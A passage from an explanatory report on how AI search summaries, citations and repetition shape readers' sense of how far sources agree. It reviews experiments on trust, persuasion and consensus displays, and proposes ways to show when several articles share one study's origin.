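The closest test with AI-written text is *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, by Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025). They had ChatGPT rewrite messages from two real disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about COVID-19. The new versions kept most of the meaning but used a more varied vocabulary. Each of 1,200 Americans then saw sets of ten social media posts. In sets with repetition, seven of the ten posts repeated a campaign's message, either word for word or in ChatGPT's versions.

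The paraphrases made readers think more people agreed with the campaign's broad claim, compared with a control group that saw no repetition. Exact copies had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. But the difference between paraphrases and copies could also have been due to chance, so the experiment does not show that rewording makes repetition more powerful. The rise in perceived agreement was larger among people who knew less about the topic, which fits the earlier result for the invented Belgian party.

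Neither kind of repetition reliably changed belief across the whole sample. Dash and colleagues suggest that the claims were too implausible to most participants, who rated them below the middle of the scale in every version of the question. They also point out that participants in the standard experiment judge new and repeated claims side by side, while theirs did not. A repeated statement may seem true mainly because it feels easier to process than the others around it, and participants in this study had little to compare it with.

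These were social media posts, and readers did not know that a model had written them. No experiment appears to have measured belief after people read a claim in an AI summary, then in the results below it, then in another assistant's answer. Any conclusion about that situation is therefore inferred from studies of trivia, headlines and posts.

### When familiarity is a good reason to believe

Trusting a familiar claim can be reasonable, depending on where people have met it, although the word "illusory" suggests a mistake. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) sets out the argument that people tend to choose trustworthy friends, newspapers and websites, so a statement they have met before may be more likely to be true than one they haven't.

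Suppose someone reads 100 statements, half of them true. She has seen 40 of them before, and because her usual sources are good, 32 of those are true. A familiar statement therefore has an 80% chance of being true, while an unfamiliar one has a 30% chance (18 of 60). If she doesn't know the subject, familiarity is a good guide to which statements are true.

Now suppose an advertiser exposes her to 24 more of the false statements. She has now encountered 64 statements, of which 32 are true, and 18 of the remaining 36 are true. Familiar and unfamiliar statements each have a 50% chance of being true, so she can no longer use familiarity to judge whether a statement is true, though it may feel exactly as it did before.

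Familiarity is a useful cue to truth only if true claims circulate more than false ones. In Goldman's terms, a repetition counts as evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Familiarity can fairly summarize many forgotten encounters with different sources, but it is a bad guide when readers know what caused it, like the students who saw three copies of one email. They had already taken the opinion into account once, and the extra copies gave them no more information about how many party members shared it.

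### Where a searcher meets the same claim again

Repetition can raise belief only if the reader encounters the claim again after reading the summary. In the one-study case, the reader might see the claim in the summary, in the newspaper's headline below it, in the shop's extract, in a search a few days later and in a second assistant's reply, which makes five encounters with one trial. Pillai and Fazio's results suggest that varying the wording doesn't prevent the effect. After a few days, the reader may remember the claim but forget that every version described the same volunteers.

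The reader's purpose probably also matters, and repetition may raise confidence most in people who aren't trying to evaluate the claim. Someone who searches for whether the supplement works is judging the claim from the start, and repetition had little effect in the studies that asked people to do this. But if they ask what time of day to take it and read in passing that it improves sleep, they are more like the participants who only read the statements.

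Repetition favours whichever side is copied more often. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between its effects on true and false statements. In the one-study case, the unfavourable trial appears in only one of the five articles, so it will tend to feel less familiar than the favourable one, even though there is one trial on each side. Repetition can also leave readers with too little confidence in a claim. If four separate trials favoured the supplement but each received a single brief report, while dozens of sites copied the one that found no benefit, the claim with more evidence would be less familiar.

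## What readers conclude from AI summaries and their citations

The experiments so far have tested how people respond to articles, posts and headlines. A smaller group gave people AI summaries and recorded how much they trusted the text, what they came to believe, or whether they would buy a product.

### The same answer with and without links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 4,927 US adults. In January 2024, Li and Aral collected Google's AI answers to nine queries, including "how often do adults need vaccines" and one about whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. Each participant read all nine answers and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share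 each answer with a friend.

The wording of the answers was the same for everyone. One group read them as plain AI answers without links. A second group read them in the layout of an ordinary Google result, with a note that AI had not written them. Four more groups each read the AI answers with one added feature. The table compares the other five groups with the first.

| What the group saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
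|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search layout, no AI label | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer with an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The difference in trust between AI search and traditional search was tiny and may be due to chance, although the paper's abstract states that people trust AI search less. The main analysis treated all 44,343 ratings as independent, even though each person gave nine of them. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups, a trust gap at least this large appeared 27% of the time. The evidence for an effect on sharing was stronger, with a comparable gap in only 2% of reshuffles.

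In this experiment, the AI label hardly changed how readers rated a specific text, although the general distrust of AI summaries in Pew's survey might lead readers to dismiss a well-supported answer.

Links raised trust by about 0.07 standard deviations, a small effect that held up when the researchers reshuffled the groups. It was statistically significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six topics.

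To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link with a bad one in some of the answers. Most of the bad links were broken, and the others led to irrelevant pages. Answers with a bad link scored only 0.02 points lower on trust, which could easily be chance. The result is less certain for irrelevant links than for broken ones, because the margin of error for irrelevant links was larger than the whole effect of adding links.

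Most participants probably never discovered the bad links. Those who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and averaged one extra click for every three answers. They did not become more suspicious when the first answer they read contained a bad link, even though people spent the most time on that answer.

### Why several links can look like corroboration

Readers who don't click can't tell a good link from a bad one, so it isn't irrational for them to trust both equally. The cited pages support about 89% of the claims in AI Overviews, so without opening them, readers can do no better than trust every claim to the same high degree. They may even be justified in trusting claims slightly more when links appear, because a model is less likely to have invented a claim if the system found a page that matches it.

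Four links in an AI summary may all trace back to one source. A link shows only that a page supports the sentence it is attached to, so four rewrites of the same supplement trial could all be cited, even if the trial were wrong. The last three would add no evidence to the first, just as Goldman's blind followers add none to the view they repeat.

Li and Aral compared answers with links to answers without them but did not vary the number of links, so their experiment can't show whether readers count each link as a separate confirmation. They also tested only the faults that are easiest to detect.

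| Problem with a citation | What a reader must do to notice it |
|---|---|
| The link is broken | Click it |
| The page is about something else | Click it and look at the page |
| The page is relevant but doesn't support the sentence | Read the page closely |
| The page supports the sentence but repeats another cited page | Open both pages and trace where each got the claim |

If readers miss broken links, they are unlikely to notice that two working links lead to the same trial.

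### How often the cited text supports the summary

Some of the answers in Li and Aral's experiment were wrong before the researchers changed any links. Google's answer about fighting inflation included measures against deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article on ways to fight deflation. Links still raised trust in this answer. Google's answer about vaccines recommended a regular tetanus booster for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range.

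Those answers date from early 2024. A more recent audit, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), examined 41,331 news article summaries from three AI browsers. The original articles supported about 83% of the summaries' sentences overall, and 88% for Microsoft Edge, the best of the three. Each summary covered a single article, so the unsupported sentences did not come from combining conflicting sources or linking to the wrong page. The 83% is not directly comparable with the 89% for AI Overviews because the two audits used different material and methods.

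The same audit found that the summaries were clearer and easier to follow than the articles, and contained less emotion and opinion. If ease of reading makes statements more believable, it could also make the unsupported sentences more believable, but the audit did not test what readers believed.

Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews make little use of some of the pages they cite. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to how many pages shaped the text, and an even worse guide to how many independent sources support it.

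### Highlighting and approval ratings

The coloured highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment came closer than the links to showing whether sources agreed. Participants learned that green marked statements for which Google had found similar content on the web, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange.

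According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but no group saw green highlighting alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange highlighting than when it had both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the fall in trust came from the orange-only answers, which scored about 0.33 points below plain AI answers, while two-colour answers scored about the same as plain ones.

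That response looks sensible. The researchers put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so readers had a reason to trust those answers less. The result suggests that readers do use information about disagreement when it appears beside the sentence it concerns. However, orange also marked claims that no other page mentions, which are less doubtful than claims that other pages contradict. Green could mark a claim from a single trial as well supported, because four copies of one article count as similar content.

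Approval ratings also affected trust. Some answers came with a line saying that a high share of users (65% to 95%) had found information on the topic helpful, while others gave a low share (5% to 35%). The numbers were random, but trust was 0.21 points lower with the low figures than with the high ones, more than twice the effect of adding links. People who find an answer helpful have usually not checked it, so even a real approval rating would be weak evidence that the answer is true.

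### One-sided summaries above balanced results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured beliefs instead of trust. (A different Xu and colleagues audited AI Overviews.) Each of 2,004 US adults saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

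About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to write each summary from the twelve results but to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then rated the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each kind of summary shifted answers towards its own side compared with the group that saw no summary.

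| What participants rated | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average person to a more favourable attitude than about 60% of those who saw no summary. The two summary groups differed by about half a standard deviation, although both were given the same twelve results.

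Only the harms summaries had a statistically significant effect on intentions and policy support. The difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance, so this result does not show that warnings change behaviour more than promises do.

Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but position made no reliable difference to intentions or policy support. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. One would expect the result for knowledge, since people who already know a subject have other evidence to weigh against a summary.

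The summaries contained no information that was missing from the results below them. Someone who had read and weighed all twelve results should therefore have learned nothing new from a summary. There are several possible reasons why people's attitudes changed anyway:

- They may have read the summary and skipped most of the results.
- The summary repeated claims from the results, so people who read both met those claims twice.
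- A single confident text may be more persuasive than a list of separate extracts.
- People may have assumed that the summary was a fair account of the evidence, and inferred that most of the evidence was on its side.

The last of these explanations matters most here because it involves a mistaken belief about how far the sources agree. It would be a reasonable inference from a false assumption, since nothing on the page said that the model had instructions to take one side. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the others. It would have been useful to include a group that saw a balanced summary. If people's attitudes moved only when the summary was one-sided, the AI format alone could not explain the change.

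Search companies don't normally tell a model to hide one side, so these summaries were more slanted than most real ones. The difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups is therefore an estimate for deliberately one-sided summaries, not for the average AI Overview. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can also influence people's opinions, even when nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade.

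### When readers see the summary and its sources

Amazon's product pages show an AI summary of customer reviews alongside the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used this format to compare how much the two influence readers. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first rated each product from the seller's description. They rated it again after seeing either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after seeing the other.

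The researchers made a positive and a negative version of every summary by reversing its judgements. For example, customers praised the camera's picture quality in one version and complained about it in the other. The reviews were also either all positive or all negative, so the summary and the reviews agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

The table shows how far a summary moved people's feelings about a product in the summary's direction, on a five-point scale. The figures come from the researchers' statistical model for a product with an average earlier rating.

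| When the summary appeared | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 points | 1.48 points |
| After the reviews | 0.16 points | 0.62 points |

Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. This may be partly because participants had just read the seller's description, which would have left their ratings less room to rise than to fall.

Summaries also had more influence when they came first. This partly fits the theory of dependent sources, which holds that someone who has already read some reviews should learn less from a summary that draws on them. By the same reasoning, reviews should have less influence when read after the summary, but they had about the same influence in either position. On a Google results page, the summary usually comes first, where it had the most influence in this experiment.

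The reviews moved ratings about 0.7 points further than the summary did when the two conflicted. When they agreed, the difference was 0.1 points, which could have been due to chance.

It was reasonable for participants to doubt the summary when it conflicted with the four reviews they saw, even though a summary that begins "Customers say" is supposed to reflect agreement among many buyers. If 90% of buyers liked a camera, the chance that four randomly chosen reviews would all be negative is one in 10,000. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked the reviews from one end of the scale.

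Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes had more influence on their ratings. People's accounts of what they rely on therefore don't always match what changes their minds. Li and Aral's trust scores have the same limitation, because a reader can give an answer a low score and still end up believing it.

### Summaries that reverse a review

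Another experiment found a much larger effect, but under unusual conditions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that researchers asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university's article calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

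The researchers had chosen reviews whose tone changed drastically in the summary, for example from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, suggests that such reversals are rare. The four models tested there turned a negative Amazon review into a positive summary in 1.4% to 2.2% of cases. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably discourage buyers.

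If 2% of summaries reversed a negative review, and each reversal raised purchases by 32 percentage points, the average increase over all reviews would be about 0.6 points. This estimate leaves out smaller changes in tone, some of which would lower purchases. The experiment is good evidence that people follow a summary when it misrepresents a review, but it does not measure how much review summaries increase sales.

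Each of these summaries was also based on one review, so the result says nothing about how people judge agreement among several.

### Summaries of what other people think

In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics and tested two kinds of AI summary. One described the arguments in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

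The percentages made people conform more to the majority view than they did after reading the comments alone. The written summaries made polarised discussions seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

If 17 commenters support a policy and three oppose it, a summary might read, "Some commenters argue that the policy would save money, while others worry that it would be unfair." The sentence is accurate and mentions both sides, but a reader could easily think the commenters were evenly split.

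The two formats can therefore lead to opposite mistakes. A written summary can hide a real majority, so readers give agreement too little weight. A percentage shows the majority but not whether the people in it reached their views separately. In the one-study case, "80% of the articles say that the supplement works" would be true, but it would probably persuade readers more than it should, because the evidence is only one trial against another.

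The extra conformity to the majority would be reasonable on a factual question that each commenter had investigated independently, but less so on a matter of political opinion. The experiment was fairly small and used simulated discussions, so the effects could differ when people search for medical or scientific information.

AI summaries may also change what people write next. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which summaries improved the quality of people's comments but also made them more similar to the summary. The summary can then become a shared source for those comments. If ten people read it and repeat its main point, a later reader may think they each reached that point independently. A model that summarises the discussion again could make the same mistake.

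### What the experiments did not ask

To find out whether AI summaries give readers a false impression of consensus, researchers would need to ask them how many independent sources they think support a claim. The table shows what researchers asked in the main experiments instead.

| Experiment | What readers saw | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | AI answers with or without links and other features | Trust in the answer, willingness to share it |
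| Xu, Dash and colleagues | One-sided summaries with balanced search results | Attitudes, intentions, policy support, trust in the summary and its usefulness |
| Wang and colleagues | Review summaries and four reviews | Feelings about the product, intention to buy, helpfulness of each source |
| UC San Diego | A product review or its summary | Intention to buy |
| Govers and colleagues | Summaries of online discussions | Changes in opinion, effects on how balanced a discussion seemed |

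The work by Govers and colleagues comes closest to testing perceived agreement. But how evenly divided a discussion seems is different from how many independent sources each side has.

The other measures can't show what readers believe about the sources, because different beliefs about the sources can produce the same confidence in a claim. Suppose two readers start with an even prior and both end up 65% sure that the supplement works. The first thinks the summary rests on one trial with a reliability of 0.65. The second thinks it rests on four independent trials, each with a reliability of 0.54. If both then learn that there was a single trial, the first reader has no reason to change her mind, while the second should lower her confidence to 54%.

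Experiments on repetition have already used questions that would suit a study of AI summaries. Weaver and colleagues asked participants what share of a group held an opinion, and Pillai and Fazio asked how many people had shared a headline. The new study could show everyone the same sentence about the supplement with four working links. For half of the readers, the links would lead to reports of four different trials, and for the other half, to four reports of one trial. The researchers would then ask how many separate trials there were and how likely it was that the supplement worked. Readers who did not open the links could not tell the two versions apart, so their answers would show what they assume when they see four links.

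## Ways to show agreement, disagreement and shared origins

A summary with four links could state how many trials they trace back to, so that readers don't have to guess. The three summaries below describe the one-study case, which has one trial on each side.

- Plain verdict: "Research shows that the supplement improves sleep."
- Count of articles: "Four of five articles report that the supplement improves sleep."
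- Count of origins: "One trial found that the supplement improves sleep and another found no benefit. Four of the five articles report the first trial."

The table gives the probability supported by each version, assuming that every trial has a reliability of 0.65 and that the reader treats articles as independent unless the summary indicates otherwise. For the plain verdict, the reader assumes only that most of five articles were favourable.

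| Summary | Even prior | 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Count of articles | 0.865 | 0.42 |
| Count of origins | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Only the last row is correct. The article count is more precise than the verdict and misleads the reader more. It would have been right only in the four-study case. A wary reader who starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely should end at about 0.66 after seeing the count, which is too high for one case and too low for the other.

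### What each design needs

Designers have several ways to add this kind of information to an answer.

| Design | What the reader learns | What the system needs | How the system produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link for each claim | Which page supports a sentence | The text of each page | Matches the sentence to a passage |
| A label on contested claims | That some page disagrees | Each page's position on the claim | Looks for pairs that contradict each other |
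| A count for and against | How many pages take each side | Each page's position | Sorts the pages and counts them |
| Sources grouped by origin | How many studies or witnesses there are | Where each page got its claim | Traces citations, quotations and shared data, then merges pages |
| A summary of each position | The reasons on each side | Each page's position and reasons | Sorts the pages, then summarises each group |

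Grouping by origin is the only one of the five methods that distinguishes the one-study case from the four-study case, but it also requires the information that is hardest to get.

### What happened when people used them

Aral and colleagues want search companies to link every nontrivial claim to a specific passage that readers can open with one click. That would make checking quicker, but people may still rarely check. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with a chatbot that displayed its citations in one of four ways. Those who had to click a badge to reveal a source clicked about four times on average, although the chatbot showed each person about 26 citations.

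Aral and colleagues also recommend badges for contested claims, and cite an experiment in which such signals reduced overreliance without slowing people down. A newer experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), is less encouraging. An AI system made two assessments of prices, one from images and one from lists of attributes. Participants followed the AI's advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions, even though disagreement was a useful clue that the AI was wrong. This may be because the interface never explained what disagreement meant.

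Labels can also distract readers from unlabelled items. In small pilot studies for *Semantic Commit* (2025), a tool that finds conflicts in stored notes, coloured markings sometimes drew users' attention entirely away from the unmarked items. The choice of colour can also mislead. One participant in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) disliked the interface's red because it looked like an error message.

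Separate summaries of each position seem popular. Users in *Context, Credibility, and Control* (2025) rated extra sources sorted by political bias, each with a short summary, 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness. They rated a standard chatbot 3.3. But people can like a feature that doesn't improve their judgement.

The best test of grouping is in Le Leu's *Examining the Impact of a Reasoning Aid* (2021). She showed 605 people 24 claims, each with six invented tweets that were all on one side, split five to one, or split evenly. Some participants saw only the tweets, some saw a diagram with the text of the tweets blurred, and some saw both. The diagram had one icon for each person and one for each post, and posts that repeated an argument were placed closer together than posts with different arguments.

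Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how much Le Leu's statistical model predicts their ratings would change with extra posts, or with extra people and extra arguments.

| What participants saw | Ten more posts | Ten more people and ten more arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets only | 13.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Diagram only | 8.8 points | 15.2 points |
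| Tweets and diagram | 10.4 points | 15.2 points |

Nobody saw more than six posts, so these figures are extrapolations, but they still show a large change in what people responded to. Le Leu writes that the effect of the number of posts reversed when people had the diagram. In her own predictions, though, the effect only shrank, by 23% when people could also see the tweets, so repetition still had some influence.

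The experiment was easier than real search in two ways. Participants had to answer three questions about the diagram correctly before they could start, which a search engine can't require. The diagram also counted authors, whom the researchers could identify because they had written the tweets themselves. It would have shown four authors who all relied on one trial as four people.

### The Consensus Meter

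For some questions, Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, displays a bar called the Consensus Meter, which shows the share of papers that answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". According to *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (Tay, 2025), the tool first retrieves about 1,500 papers and reranks them by relevance and by signs of quality such as citation counts and journal reputation. It then summarises at most 10, 20 or 50 of them, depending on the mode.

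*AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, reports tests from September 2025. The tool did well in many of them, and the tester noticed no invented references, but the meter did worse. For the question "Can ivermectin treat cancer?", the written answer included the caveat that there was not enough evidence in humans, while the meter's graph leaned heavily towards yes. The graphs were similarly skewed for craniosacral therapy, for essential oils and memory, and for whether skin absorbs fentanyl quickly.

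McGill OSS blames the meter's misleading results on the small number of papers and on a count that does not seem to reflect each study's quality. The tester chose the questions and mostly used the free mode, so the examples don't show how often the meter misleads. But the criticism about quality applies to any unweighted count.

In an example from *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025), the meter sorted papers on whether chess lessons improve children's school performance into seven for yes, two for possibly, four for mixed and four for no. None of the seven favourable papers was a randomised trial, a systematic review or a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results). The stronger studies were among the more negative ones, and Tay concludes that the evidence points to no effect.

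The jury theorem formula shows how much the papers' reliability can matter. Suppose we leave out the six undecided papers and the other eleven are independent. If all eleven have a reliability of 0.65, the probability that the seven favourable papers are right and the four unfavourable ones wrong is 0.865, the same as for a split of four to one. If the favourable papers have a reliability of 0.55 and the unfavourable ones 0.7, that probability is 0.12.

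A count of papers can also include the same evidence twice. If three small trials favour a treatment and a review pools them, the count shows four papers in favour, but the evidence comes from only three trials. Tay adds that a count doesn't show the size of each effect, and that journals publish positive findings more readily than negative ones.

Consensus does not appear to have replied publicly to McGill OSS. It had already released a version that gave details of the methods, dates and journals behind each answer, which Le Roy (2025) described in February 2025 in *Consensus.app now has a consensus meter*. Tay used those details to spot the pattern in the chess papers, but the bar still gave a study of 50 people the same weight as one of 5,000.

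The medical service OpenEvidence (2026) announced in July that it would grade the strength of the evidence cited in each answer. Good grading would help with the chess question, but it would not show that two well-designed papers had used the same patients.

### A system that looks for conflict

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, describe a system that checks retrieved passages for conflict before it writes an answer.

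1. A small language model reads five passages, extracts the answer each one gives, and scores how strongly the passage supports it.
2. The system merges answers that differ only in wording, such as "NYC" and "New York City".
3. It turns each score into a share of belief and a share of ignorance. With two possible answers, a score of 8 becomes 0.8 belief and 0.2 ignorance.
4. It combines the passages one after another, and moves 60% of any conflict between them into ignorance.
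5. If the final ignorance is below 0.35, a larger model answers directly. From there up to 0.65 it describes the disagreement, and above that it declines to give a definite answer.

If one passage favours the supplement and another opposes it, each with a score of 8, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The final ignorance is about 0.42, which is the sum of 0.2 × 0.2, for what neither passage settles, and 60% of the conflict. The model therefore reports to the reader that the sources disagree.

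The researchers tested the system on questions with unreliable or contradictory passages. They compared it with plain retrieval and Corrective RAG, an earlier method that tries to repair poor search results.

| | Plain retrieval | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an unsupported or contradicted statement | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts it described without taking an unjustified side | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
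| Gave no definite answer | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |
| Seconds per question | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

This is a clear improvement, although the system still mishandled almost half of the conflicts. It used Llama 3 models from 2024, so a newer model might do better. The evaluation covered only the answers, not how readers interpreted them.

The system has no way to discount copies. Hossain and colleagues intend two passages that give the same answer in different words to count as more support than one, and they treat all passages as equally reliable. In the one-study case, this can hide the dissent completely if the passages come in a certain order, even though their order has no bearing on the evidence. If all five passages score 8, the published formulas give an ignorance of 0.48 when the unfavourable passage comes last, so the model would describe the disagreement. When that passage comes anywhere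 earlier, the copies after it lower ignorance to about 0.1 or less, and the model would answer that the supplement works without mentioning the other trial.

### Why origins are hard to trace

A system must recognise copies before it can discount them. Hamborg, Meschenmoser and colleagues (2019) observe in *NewsDeps* that news articles, unlike scientific papers, have no formal citations and rarely tell readers where their information came from. Their tool infers which articles drew on others, using methods from plagiarism detection to measure how similar they are. It arranges the articles by date and connects them with lines whose width varies with their similarity.

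Paraphrase weakens this method because a thorough rewrite shares few words with its source. Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't solve the problem, because reports of separate trials with the same result also have similar meanings. Shared details such as an identical quotation are better evidence of copying, but a short summary is likely to leave them out.

Shared data are even harder to detect. GRADE Working Group's *Do You Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) discusses a study by Spick and colleagues that compared the number of papers using 36 major health datasets with a forecast from trends before 2023. The post describes a possibly systematic and AI-assisted flood of formulaic manuscripts. Two papers that use the same dataset can have different authors, questions and wording, yet an error in the dataset would affect both. The dataset's name may appear only in the full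 text, and Consensus, for example, has little more than the abstract for most paywalled papers.

A tool can also group separate studies together by mistake. If it counted the trials in the four-study case as one, the summary would support a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.865, and a real consensus would look like a tie. When a system can't determine whether the articles share a trial, writing "these four articles may describe the same trial" is safer than counting them as one trial or as four.

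### False balance and lost time

The main objection to displaying disagreement is that it can make a settled question look open. McGill OSS asked eight AI tools about the benefits of homeopathy for respiratory infections. Homeopathy has no such benefits, but ChatGPT's answer left the user to choose between the homeopaths and the scientific consensus. Separate summaries of each position carry the same risk, because giving them equal length suggests that they are equally well supported.

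A related risk is that readers would soon learn to ignore contested-claim labels if they appeared too often. Suppose a label appears whenever at least one of five independent pages disagrees with the others. If each page is right 85% of the time, 56% of questions would get the label, including many with a clear answer.

The objection applies to a bare phrase such as "studies disagree", but less to a summary that also describes the support for each side. "Five large trials found no benefit, and one small trial did" mentions the dissent without making the sides look equal. The right format also depends on the kind of conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) recommends a neutral account of both sides for conflicting opinions, but one combined answer for pages that complement each other.

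Showing agreement and shared origins need not add much time. In Le Leu's experiment, people took 48 seconds per claim with the diagram and tweets, and 50 with the tweets alone. EvidentialRAG added 0.9 seconds to each answer. But speed and ease was one of the two most common reasons participants in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* gave for preferring the version with a summary. One participant who preferred ordinary results found the summary "redundant" because it needed checking anyway. A line about origins spares readers some of that checking, but a long account of every minor objection would only give them more to read.

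### Checks a reader can make

Until summaries show where their information comes from, readers have to find out themselves. For decisions about health, money, law or civic matters, Aral and colleagues propose a "two-click rule" of opening at least two primary sources behind the answer. The links often lead to secondary sources, so following the rule usually takes more than two clicks.

Someone who asked about the supplement could start by opening two of the cited articles and checking whether the study name, university and number of volunteers match. If they do, the two articles count as one source, though the other two might report something else. If they differ, there are at least two trials.

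The next step is to find the trial itself and read its abstract. This takes a few minutes, and readers often learn details missing from the summary, such as the volunteers' ages, the trial's length or who paid for it. Amy Bergeron, a medical librarian whom McGill OSS interviewed, similarly tells her audiences to use AI tools to find references, then read those references and not put too much faith in the summary.

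Neither step reliably finds opposing evidence. Two articles picked at random from the five include the unfavourable one only 40% of the time, and never if the summary links only to pages that support it. The reader has to look for dissent directly, for example by searching for trials that found no benefit. The wording of the question also affects the answer. When McGill OSS asked the tool Consensus about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy, the answer was favourable, but when it asked for the "scientific consensus", the tool drew on different papers and reported that there was too little high-quality evidence.

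A dissenting page deserves the same scrutiny as the rest. If it reports a trial of its own, the reader can compare that trial's size and methods with those of the favourable one. If it only criticises the favourable trial, it adds no new data, but it may identify a flaw that undermines all four articles.
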